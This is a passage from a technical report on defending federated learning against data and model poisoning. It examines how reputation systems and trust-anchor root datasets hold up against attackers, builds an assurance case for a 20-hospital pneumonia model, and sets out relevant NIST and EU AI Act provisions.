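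Seidi and colleagues give a proof that the ratings converge to each center's true reliability if the feedback is reliable, but the proof has an error. Suppose the true reliability is 0.8, a single peer reports exactly 0.8 in every round, all ratings start at 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The formula raises the rating from 1 to 1.08, away from 0.8, and the rating keeps rising in later rounds.

### Reputation inherits the detector's errors

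All of these systems build the reputation from some judgment made in each round. Suppose a detector passes or fails every client, so $s_t$ is 1 or 0. In the long run, a moving average of these verdicts fluctuates around the client's pass rate, whatever the memory and the starting value. A malicious client fails at the detector's true-positive rate (TPR) and an honest one at its false-positive rate (FPR), so the average gap between them is

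$$\bar r_{\text{honest}} - \bar r_{\text{malicious}} = (1-\text{FPR}) - (1-\text{TPR}) = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A longer memory reduces the fluctuations in a client's reputation but doesn't change its average. The variance of the reputation is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ times that of a single verdict, or 1/19 for a memory of 0.9. For example, if a detector catches 96% of malicious clients and wrongly fails 25.6% of honest ones, a client that fails in a single round could easily be honest. After many rounds, honest clients have reputations around 0.74 and malicious ones around 0.04, with standard deviations of about 0.10 and 0.05, so the server can tell them apart. If the detector fails both kinds equally often, their average reputations are the same and a longer memory doesn't help.

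In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) tested how closely reputation follows the detector. In crowdsourced federated learning, anyone can sign up for a training task, and reputation helps decide who gets the work. They ran several detectors with 20 clients, 6 of them malicious, measured the two rates, and simulated the resulting reputations. The table gives their results for a backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST with heterogeneous clients. SSMTD and AutoDFL are earlier reputation systems, and DeepSight is a clustering defense.

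| Detector | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 0.960 | 0.256 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| FLAME | 0.963 | 0.414 | 0.549 | 0.603 |
| SSMTD | 0.968 | 0.469 | 0.499 | 0.566 |
| AutoDFL | 0.492 | 0.287 | 0.205 | 0.354 |
| DeepSight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.214 |

The order is the same in the last two columns, but the gaps don't match exactly. DeepSight flagged nobody and still produced a gap of 0.214 because Bouchiha and Blanc mix the verdict with a softer score based on distances between updates. That score evidently favored honest clients in the simulation. All five simulated gaps are within 0.01 of 0.21 + 0.7 × (TPR − FPR), as expected if the verdict had 70% of the weight.

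Multi-Krum's gap was 0.718 when clients had similar data and hardly changed when their data were heterogeneous. With heterogeneous data, AutoDFL's gap fell from 0.672 to 0.354 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.724 to 0.390 on CIFAR-10. AutoDFL scores each update by how much it improves the model on validation data, so its reputations depend on a reference dataset. But a backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean data, and AutoDFL caught only about half of the malicious clients when the honest clients' data also varied.

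Reputation can also favor attackers if the detector flags honest clients more often than malicious ones. Against another backdoor, on traffic-sign images distributed evenly among the clients, AutoDFL flagged 18.3% of the malicious clients and 30.8% of the honest ones. By the formula, a long memory of these verdicts would give the malicious clients a reputation of about 0.82 and the honest ones about 0.69.

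Some false positives come from the rules themselves. Multi-Krum was set to keep 13 of the 20 updates in every round, so it rejects seven clients even when all are honest. When the backdoor attack ran from the first round, its false positive rate (FPR) was 0.07, or one of the 14 honest clients per round. When the attack began in round 60, the FPR was 0.26. A simpler explanation for the increase than the one Bouchiha and Blanc give is that all seven clients rejected in each round before the attack are behaving honestly. Averaging 60 rounds at 7/20 and 40 at 1/14 gives 0.24, close to the measured value. Bouchiha and Blanc attribute the increase to late attackers having more time to blend in.

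Their own defense, R2-NNM, feeds reputation back into the detector. Before applying Multi-Krum, it averages each update with its nearest neighbors, giving more weight to neighbors with a good reputation. This weighting barely changed the detection rates. In the setting of the table, they were 0.962 and 0.255 with reputation and 0.960 and 0.256 without it. When the federation grew from 20 to 100 clients, the TPR fell from 0.96 to 0.86 with reputation and from 0.97 to 0.85 without it.

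The penalties of Syros and colleagues show the same dependence in real training runs. The team tested them together with clustering, and with no other defense, on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. A fifth of the clients were malicious. When all clients had similar data, the backdoor worked on 1.5% of the test images. With heterogeneous data, it worked on 86 to 93%, almost as often as without a defense, because the clusters no longer separated the malicious clients from the honest ones.

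Their full defense adds a cleaning step that trains a fresh copy of the model on synthetic data, which reduced the EMNIST figures to between 1.75 and 16.5%. The data generator starts from a small set of clean examples from the clients' distribution, so the improvement came from a step that uses trusted data. The cleaning failed on heterogeneous CIFAR-10, where the backdoor still worked on 81 to 93% of the images.

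### One bad round in ten

A client that behaves well most of the time has a good reputation by any reasonable formula. Suppose the memory is 0.9 and the client scores 0 in every tenth round and 1 in the others. Its reputation is lowest just after the bad round, at 0.9 times the highest value $r$. Nine good rounds bring it back up to

$$r = 1 - 0.9^9\,(1 - 0.9\,r)$$

which gives $r \approx 0.94$. The reputation therefore moves between about 0.85 and 0.94. Rahmati and Rahmati report that their honest clients stayed above 0.85, so a cutoff that excluded this attacker would probably exclude some honest clients as well.

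The reputation is also at its peak, 0.94, when the client attacks, because the server adjusts it only afterwards. The bad update therefore gets nearly full weight. An attacker with ten clients could have them take turns, so that one attacks in every round while each sends clean updates in 90% of rounds.

Crude attacks are easier to spot in their system. A client that reverses its update can score −1 instead of 0, and its reputation then moves between about 0.69 and 0.88. A client that sends a subtler update scoring 0.5 keeps a reputation between 0.92 and 0.97.

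The harm from one bad round in ten depends on the attack. The honest rounds in between can repair a general loss of accuracy, but some backdoors last longer. Syros and colleagues tested two backdoors designed to survive after the attackers leave.

The formulas differ in how many suspicious rounds a client can have before its reputation declines in the long run. Assumpcao and Villas multiply reputation by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one. Since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, one good round more than makes up for a bad one. A client whose every second round is bad never falls below 0.85, and its reputation declines in the long run only if more than 53% of its rounds are bad. If a formula instead subtracts 0.15 for a bad round and adds 0.05 for a good one, the threshold is 25%.

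| System | Starting value | Share of suspicious rounds it forgives | Behavior tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and Rahmati | 1 | No limit, as reputation settles near the average score | Reversed updates from round 10, with some attackers pausing around rounds 40–50 |
| Assumpcao and Villas | 1 | 53% | One client that always attacks |
| Syros and colleagues | No penalty | $r/(p+r)$, or 50% if $p = r$ | A fixed set of attackers, with a varying number in each round |
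| Younesi and colleagues | 0.5 | 25% | Attacks in 30% of rounds |
| Seidi and colleagues | 1 | Depends on the raters | Honest at first, then growing noise |
| Bouchiha and Blanc | 0.5 | No limit, as reputation settles near the average score | Backdoor attacks from round 60, but simulated reputations as if clients attacked throughout |

With a memory of 0.9, ten honest rounds with a score of 1 raise a reputation of 0.3 to about 0.76, so the formula doesn't support Rahmati and Rahmati's argument that this memory prevents attackers from recovering quickly during a pause. Rahmati and Rahmati also concede that an attacker who knows the scoring method could craft harmful updates that keep a high similarity.

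Only Younesi and colleagues tested clients that alternate between honest and malicious behavior throughout training. Their attackers misbehaved in 30% of rounds, just above the 25% at which reputation gains and losses cancel out if the server recognizes every attack. With perfect detection, such a client loses 0.01 reputation per round on average, but its reputation rises if the server recognizes fewer than five in six attacks. An attacker that misbehaved in 20% of rounds would gain reputation even if the server caught every attack.

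On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, the system kept 87.0% accuracy against the alternating attackers. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as a measure of how well the system finds malicious clients. But the F1 score on MNIST is 0.958 with no attack, when there are no malicious clients to find, so at least some of these scores may measure the model's classification instead. Either way, the system did badly against ALIE, an attack in which malicious clients estimate the spread of honest updates and stay within it. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score fell from 0.855 to 0.293 and the loss rose from 1.49 to 3.85.

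The attackers in the medical experiments also built a reputation before attacking. Those that added the least noise kept a high rating for a long time. When the honest period grew from 5 to 20 rounds, the variance of ratings across the centers fell from 0.0006 to 0.0003. A smaller variance means the ratings of good and bad centers are closer together, although Seidi and colleagues take it as a sign that their method separates the clients better.

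### Sharing a round with an attacker

FPP evaluates each round as a whole, so it penalizes honest clients who happen to train alongside an attacker. Assumpcao and Villas expect the honest clients' reputations to recover in later rounds. This worked in their test, with one attacker among 12 clients and six clients per round. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, which takes 18 bad rounds, while the honest clients stayed at 0.85 or higher.

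With more attackers, the honest clients would lose reputation too. If 20% of a large federation is malicious and one attacker is enough to spoil a round, the five other clients in an honest client's group include an attacker 67% of the time, which is above the 53% at which reputations decline. The attackers' reputations fall faster because all of their rounds are bad. The server gradually stops choosing them and the honest clients can recover, but until then it throws away most of the training.

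A malicious client can also get honest clients penalized without sending a bad update. The server relies on the losses that nine clients report. If eight of them truthfully report a loss of 1, the same as for the last approved model, and the ninth reports 4, the average is 1.33. The server then discards a good round and penalizes everyone who trained in it. The server is also likely to select the liar for the next round, because it picks the clients with the highest losses.

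### New identities

Rahmati and Rahmati, Assumpcao and Villas, and Seidi and colleagues all give new clients the maximum starting reputation. An attacker with a bad record can therefore leave and rejoin under another name, and one that does this every round always keeps full weight. With a memory factor of 0.9 and a score of 0 in every round, a new client's weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. These add up to 10, so each new identity gives the attacker the equivalent of ten rounds at full weight.

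The selection rule of Rahmati and Rahmati makes this worse because it fills 70% of the places in each round with the clients that have the highest reputations. Honest clients' similarity scores are below 1, so their reputations fall a little once they take part, and a newcomer with a reputation of exactly 1 outranks all of them.

Starting new clients at a lower reputation makes a new identity less useful to an attacker. Under the gains and losses of Younesi and colleagues, a client that starts at 0.5 and attacks at once drops to 0.35 after one detected attack and 0.20 after two. With their baseline threshold of 0.5, the server excludes clients below 0.25, so this client is excluded after two detected attacks. But an honest newcomer needs ten good rounds to reach 1, and an attacker can also reach 1 by behaving honestly for ten rounds before attacking.

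Younesi and colleagues assume that nobody can forge identities, while Rahmati and Rahmati list fake identities among the attacks that need a separate defense. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that workers might have to put down a deposit, so that each new identity would cost money. Their formula for reputation across tasks works against this deterrent, because it gives a worker's past little weight until the worker has completed several tasks. A new worker's first good task therefore determines almost all of its reputation.

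### Clients the server rarely sees

Reputation is useful only if the server sees the same clients repeatedly. If a federation has a million phones and selects 1,000 per round for 2,000 rounds, each phone takes part twice on average. About 14% never take part and 27% take part once. Roughly 43% of all updates come from phones the server has never seen before. If a malicious phone attacks both times it takes part, a moving average with a memory of 0.9 gives it a weight of 1 the first time and 0.9 the second.

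The experiments with attackers were much smaller. Younesi and colleagues used 100 clients, each chosen about 20 times. Rahmati and Rahmati used 50 clients, which took part about 40 times each on average. Assumpcao and Villas ran a test with 345 clients, but all of them were honest. The results therefore apply to federations of hospitals or companies rather than phones.

Some reputation scores are also lower for clients simply because they are rarely selected. If participation is measured as a share of all rounds, a phone that the server picks once in a thousand rounds has almost none, however willing it is to take part. With the settings of Younesi and colleagues, that phone's score for regular behavior could not exceed about 0.3.

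### An anchor or the memory of one

Reputation by itself can't replace a trust anchor. In the earlier example of two federations with relabeled digits, the server would compute the same reputations for both, so the honest clients in one of them would have bad reputations. Carrying reputation across rounds relaxes the honest-majority assumption a little, because honest clients can be in the minority in some rounds as long as they are in the majority overall.

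If the round scores come from a root dataset, memory can smooth out noise in the reference but can't correct its bias. The reference also seems to matter more than the memory. With 30% of clients sending reversed updates, Rahmati and Rahmati measured 95.8% accuracy for FLTrust, which has server data and no memory, and 95.1% for their own system, which has memory and no server data. The difference is small, and the attack was crude.

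Memory also makes the anchor's errors last longer. Suppose an attacker reverses the reference for 20 rounds. With a memory of 0.9 and honest clients scoring 0 each round, their reputations fall from 1 to 0.12. Seven rounds after the operator repairs the reference, they have recovered to only 0.58. If the system permanently bans clients with low reputations, the honest clients it banned stay excluded even after the repair. An operator who finds a bad root dataset should also reset the reputations or recompute them from saved updates.

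A client's own past can serve as an anchor if the operator has a reason to trust it. For example, if an auditor has checked a hospital's equipment before it joins, the hospital's early updates show what its honest behavior looks like. The server can use them to detect a later takeover of the hospital's machines. DiverseFL makes a similar assumption when it takes a data sample from each client at the start. But the server has to keep the early record fixed. Younesi and colleagues compare each update with a moving average of the client's past updates, so an attacker that changes its updates slowly enough also shifts the average.

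## Building a security argument on a trust anchor

An operator who relies on a trust anchor needs to convince others, such as hospital managers or regulators, that the model is safe from poisoning. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies such arguments to the safety of machine-learning components, and *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also covers security.

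A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "no scan in the root dataset has a wrong label". Evidence is an observation or measurement, such as the results of a second labeling. The argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish the claim.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would break one of these steps. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types:

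- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a scan that is plainly mislabeled.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, the second labeler may have seen the first labeler's answers.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, all the labels may be right, but an attacker may have altered the images.

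*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes software in which an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The developers have to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is minor. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and severity for each defeater. The method does not determine how much doubt is acceptable, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that practitioners have to set those thresholds themselves.

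Evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, suggest a measure of this. If the evidence has probability $p$ when the claim is true and $q$ when it is false, its weight is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The weight of a piece of evidence is close to 1 if the evidence is strong and close to 0 if it is about as likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose a model passes its accuracy test 95% of the time if the root dataset is representative and 90% of the time if it is badly skewed. Passing the test then has a weight of only (0.95 − 0.90)/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.03. If a radiologist instead relabels a random 60 of 300 scans and finds no errors, the weight is about 0.5 when the alternative is that five labels are wrong, because the sample would miss all five about a third of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough estimates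 to exact numbers, but the comparison shows why an operator shouldn't count good accuracy as evidence for the anchor.

### A claim for twenty hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. A university runs the server, and every hospital takes part in all 500 rounds. The root dataset has 300 scans, 100 from each of three hospitals outside the federation. The server uses FLTrust and multiplies each trust score by the hospital's reputation.

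The operator might claim that if at most eight of the hospitals are malicious, poisoning raises the model's error rate by at most 5 percentage points, both overall and for each patient group on a written list. Eight is 40% of the hospitals, the highest share that FLTrust withstood on all six datasets in 2021. The claim depends on six premises:

1. The root dataset was clean when the operator collected it.
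2. Nobody has altered it since.
3. It represents the hospitals' current data.
4. With a sound reference, the scoring rule limits what malicious hospitals can do.
5. The server runs the rule as stated.
6. Each reputation belongs to a lasting identity.

### Clean when collected and unchanged since

To support the first premise, the operator can have two radiologists label every scan separately and discuss any disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model's error fell by 30% when the labels came from discussion among three specialists instead of a majority vote among the same three. The operator can also record which hospital and scanner produced each image.

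The strongest objection to the argument is that an attacker could subtly alter a correctly labeled scan. Professional annotators missed over 86% of such images in the META-SIFT study, so having more radiologists review the scans would not help much. The operator can make the attack harder by copying scans directly from the three hospitals' archives without announcing in advance which ones it will take. The remaining doubt is that an attacker may already have access to one of the archives, each of which supplies a third of the root dataset.

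The evidence for the second premise is the digital signatures of three people, who sign the dataset after the radiologists finish. The server verifies the signatures before every round. But a signature on the scans doesn't cover the code that loads them. A loading script could swap the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy", and every signature would still be valid. So the signers also have to sign the loading code and its settings. They have to keep their keys safe too, and someone who controls the computer on which they sign could deceive all of them.

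### Representing current patients

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to specify the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. In ordinary machine learning, these requirements apply to the training data. A federation's operator can't inspect the hospitals' data, so the root dataset is the only training-related data it can apply them to directly.

In this example, relevance means that the root scans come from the kinds of scanners that the 20 hospitals use. Completeness is harder to achieve. Two sexes, four age groups, five types of scanner and two diagnoses make 80 combinations, which leaves fewer than four scans for each. Adding four regions makes 320 combinations, more than the 300 scans in the root dataset. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a model for detecting kidney failure. Its training data was 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for both sexes. With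 the same imbalance, the root dataset would have 281 men and 19 women.

Every three months, the hospitals can report how many patients they have in each category, and the operator can compare the totals with the root dataset. A malicious hospital can misreport its own numbers, but not those of the other 19.

Unrecorded differences between hospitals are a more serious defeater. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting COVID-19 deaths in intensive care are very sensitive to admission criteria, which change with the number of free beds. Two hospitals could have the same mix of ages and scanners but differ greatly in how ill their patients are. Accuracy without an attack wouldn't reveal the problem, since in the bias tests it barely changed even when the protection had failed. The operator can limit the claim to groups that have enough root scans and name the groups it leaves out, but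 it can't list differences it doesn't know about.

### From a sound reference to a limited effect

The argument is weakest at the fourth premise. The condition for FLTrust's published convergence guarantee never holds, so the only proven limits are on the length and direction of each round's combined update.

These limits still let the model move far over 500 rounds. Suppose 12 honest hospitals have trust scores of 0.5 and eight malicious ones have scores of 0.3. The malicious hospitals then hold 2.4 of the total weight of 8.4, or 29%. If they all send the same update, the part of it at right angles to the reference moves the model by about 27% of the reference's length each round. Over 500 rounds, this adds up to 136 times the reference's length, if that length stays the same and neither the root scans nor the honest hospitals push the model back.

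The remaining evidence comes from tests. The closest published one is by Cao and colleagues on CH-MNIST, a set of cancer tissue images, with 40 clients that all took part in every round. With eight malicious clients, FLTrust's highest error was 0.14, under a backdoor attack, compared with 0.10 for plain averaging without an attack. The increase of 4 percentage points is within the operator's limit of 5.

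PoisonedFL is a rebutting defeater because it raised FLTrust's error rate by far more than 5 points in the original tests, though it did much less damage in the shorter runs of Mouri and colleagues. The operator would have to run PoisonedFL on its own model for all 500 rounds, with eight malicious hospitals. If the error rises by more than 5 points, the defeater stands, and the operator has to weaken the claim or change the system, for example by requiring a minimum similarity to the reference. If the error stays within that limit, the residual doubt is that a better attack may exist that nobody has tried.

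### How far laboratory results carry over

Evidence from one system doesn't always apply to another. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that judges test results and was checked against an earlier version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, that check is no evidence about the new parts. Similarly, tests that divide one collection of tissue images among 40 simulated clients are weak evidence about a system that uses X-rays from 20 real hospitals.

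In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that laboratory tests mostly exaggerate the danger of poisoning. Many tests assume that a fifth to a half of the clients are malicious, that the attackers take part in every round, and that all clients have similar data and equally reliable devices. Chen and colleagues instead simulated 100 clients, of which between 1 and 10% were malicious, and selected ten at random in each round. The clients differed in their data, computing power and connections, and the server used plain averaging with no defense.

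Several backdoor attacks worked almost every time on many of the six datasets under idealized conditions, but their success was much less consistent under more realistic ones. On Texas100, a dataset of 67,330 hospital discharge records, the edge-case backdoor still worked consistently, but three other attacks were much less successful. Several attacks also remained effective on photographs and two text datasets. On a dataset of shopping records, one backdoor worked well at a particular share of malicious clients, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed at that share, which would have alerted the operator.

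These results are less reassuring for hospitals than for phones. With 10% of the clients selected at random, a particular client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected in five given consecutive rounds. In the 20-hospital federation, every hospital takes part in every round, so an attacker inside one of them never has to wait. The 10% limit would also correspond to only two of the 20 hospitals. Chen and colleagues focus on federations of many devices and report results only for backdoors, so their experiments provide little evidence about attacks that lower accuracy in general.

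They do give operators a useful method. They measure an attack's average success over the last 10% of rounds, how much that success varies, and how much normal accuracy falls. An operator that looked only at the final round could miss a backdoor that works only in some rounds. In the hospital example, the operator should therefore examine the last 50 rounds.

Chen and colleagues also list 14 federated learning platforms. Only three offer defenses against poisoning, and the defenses named, Krum and Bulyan, both compare clients with one another. An operator who wants to use a root dataset would probably have to add the scoring rule to the platform and then show that the added code is correct.

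### The server and the hospitals' identities

An auditor can check the fifth premise by repeating the server's calculations. For a model with a million four-byte parameters, the updates from 20 hospitals over 500 rounds take up 40 gigabytes, which is small enough for the auditor to recompute every round instead of a sample. The hospitals keep a signed record of each update they send and each model they receive, so that the server can't show the auditor a false history.

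The server trains on small batches of root scans, so a dishonest operator could still influence the result by trying many random seeds until one produced a batch whose reference favored certain hospitals. An auditor repeating the calculation with the same seed would get the same answer and miss the manipulation. To prevent this, the hospitals can jointly fix all the seeds before training begins. The auditor could still miss errors if it used the same faulty code as the server. Having a second team write its own version from the published rule would reduce this risk.

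The sixth premise is easy to support here because hospitals are legal entities that sign contracts and can't repeatedly rejoin under new names. But a hospital's behavior can change even if its identity doesn't. An attacker who takes over a hospital's computers in round 300 inherits the good reputation the hospital earned in the first 299 rounds. Errors in the scores used to compute reputation also carry over into it. With only 20 hospitals, all present in every round, the operator could test whether the model is just as robust without reputation. If it is, the security argument needs one fewer premise.

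The claim needs all six premises, so small doubts about each one add up. If each premise is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. For the whole argument to reach 95%, each premise would have to be about 99.1% likely. The premises aren't independent, though, because an attacker who controls the server can break the second and the fifth at once.

### Checks during training

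The operator can't settle these questions once and for all, since data, staff and attackers change. It can run five checks during training:

| Check | How to run it | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and versioned root data | Three people sign each version of the scans, labels and loading code, and the server verifies the signatures before each round | Poison that was present at signing, or a server that skips the check |
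| Two references | Separate teams collect scans from different sources, and the server records how well the two references agree | Errors that both sources share, and patient groups that both lack |
| Planted test clients | The operator creates good and bad updates from separate scans and scores them without adding them to the model | Attacks that the operator did not think of |
| Zero scores by group | The server records which hospitals score zero, along with their scanners, regions and patients | Malicious hospitals with small positive scores |
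| Scheduled renewal | The operator replaces 25 scans a month, so the whole dataset changes in a year | Slow poisoning by a source of new scans |

The planted updates have to come from scans outside the root dataset. Suppose someone has swapped all the root labels. If the operator creates its good update from the root scans and its bad update by swapping their labels again, the good update will match the reference and the bad one won't. The test will look normal, although only the "bad" update is correct. With separate, correctly labeled scans, the good update would score zero and the bad one would score well, which would reveal the swap.

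This also helps when most hospitals suddenly score zero and the server can't tell whether the hospitals or the reference changed. If the planted good update still gets its usual score, the reference is probably intact. The operator has to protect the separate scans as carefully as the root dataset, because a mistake in them could make a sound reference look broken.

The CH-MNIST tests show the limits of planted updates. When 60% of the root images came from one class, the four older attacks raised FLTrust's error to at most 0.20, while the adaptive attack raised it to 0.89. An operator who tried only the older attacks would have concluded that the defense still worked reasonably well.

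Recording zero scores by group can reveal a gap in the reference. Suppose that five of the 20 hospitals score zero for several weeks, and that four of them are among the six that use a certain brand of scanner. If the five were a random selection, the chance of at least four using that brand would be only 1.4%. The root dataset probably has too few scans from this brand, but malware spread through the scanner maker's software would produce the same pattern. The scores alone can't distinguish these causes, so the operator could ask those hospitals for a few scans and have its own radiologists label them, or send someone to inspect the machines.

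Renewing the root scans also gives an attacker a chance to poison them. If one of the three source hospitals is compromised and supplies a third of the new scans, 50 of the 300 root scans could be poisoned after six months, though each month's change might be too small to notice. The operator should therefore rescore a set of saved updates with the new version and compare the scores with those from both last month's version and the version of a year ago. Real changes in patients will also make the scores drift, so someone has to examine the new scans whenever the difference is large.

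### The burden compared with an honest majority

The alternative is to use Krum, which tolerates at most eight malicious hospitals out of 20, and argue that no more than eight are malicious. This argument needs no root dataset, so the first three premises are unnecessary. It still needs an honest server, lasting identities and a rule that works when its conditions hold.

For a small group of hospitals, the assumption that limits the number of malicious clients may be quite safe if hospitals are compromised independently. If each of 20 hospitals has a 5% chance of being compromised during training, the chance that nine or more are is about 2 in 10 million, far lower than a 5% chance that the root dataset is poisoned. But hospitals often buy the same software. If 12 of them use the same remote-access program and there is a 2% chance that an attacker exploits a flaw in it to compromise them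 all, the risk of a malicious majority is at least 2%. The operator would have to know a good deal about all 20 hospitals' computer systems to estimate this risk.

The root dataset is also faster to check than the clients. At two minutes per scan, a radiologist can relabel all of it in ten hours. Inspecting the security of 20 hospitals would take far longer, and the results would be out of date as soon as someone installed new software. The operator controls who can change the root dataset but not who can log in at a member hospital.

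On the other hand, the attacker needs to compromise nine hospitals to break the honest-majority assumption but only one dataset to break the anchor. Several people can guard the dataset, and the checks above make tampering harder to hide, but the dataset remains a single point of failure. Both arguments also depend on the server, which is another single point of failure.

The model can fail even when most hospitals are honest, because an outlier rule also needs the honest hospitals to resemble one another. In the CH-MNIST test, only a fifth of the clients were malicious, well within the assumed limit, but the errors under the worst attack were 0.95 for Krum, 0.55 for the trimmed mean and 0.47 for the median, compared with 0.14 for FLTrust. The root dataset is therefore useful for the 20 hospitals even if most of them are honest. Its main benefit may be better protection against a malicious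 minority, since there is much less evidence on medical data that it withstands a malicious majority.

The server could also apply FLTrust in every round, compare its result with the median, and stop for an investigation if they differ much more than usual. An attacker would then have to manipulate both results to avoid an alarm. If the hospitals are very different, the results would often diverge even without an attack, so the operator would first have to measure how much they normally differ.

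### What NIST and the EU AI Act say

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST report AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning and discusses possible defenses and their limits. It covers model poisoning, in which malicious clients in federated learning send poisoned updates. According to the report, these updates can lower accuracy in general or cause particular errors, and determined attackers can get around robust aggregation rules by designing updates that satisfy them. Because the report offers terminology and guidance rather than requirements, an operator can use it to list possible defeaters but not to prove security.

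Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorized third parties who try to change how the systems work by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning.

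The terms don't fit federated learning well. A hospital that relabels its own scans commits data poisoning in the Act's sense. A hospital that writes a malicious update directly changes neither the training data nor a pre-trained component, so neither term clearly covers the attack. The general duty of resilience probably covers the attack if an outsider has broken into the hospital, but it is less clear whether a member hospital that turns malicious is an "unauthorized third party". Article 15 doesn't prescribe a defense, so the provider has to explain why a root dataset or an outlier rule is appropriate.

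*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed these high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The pneumonia model would probably fall under the later date because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess.
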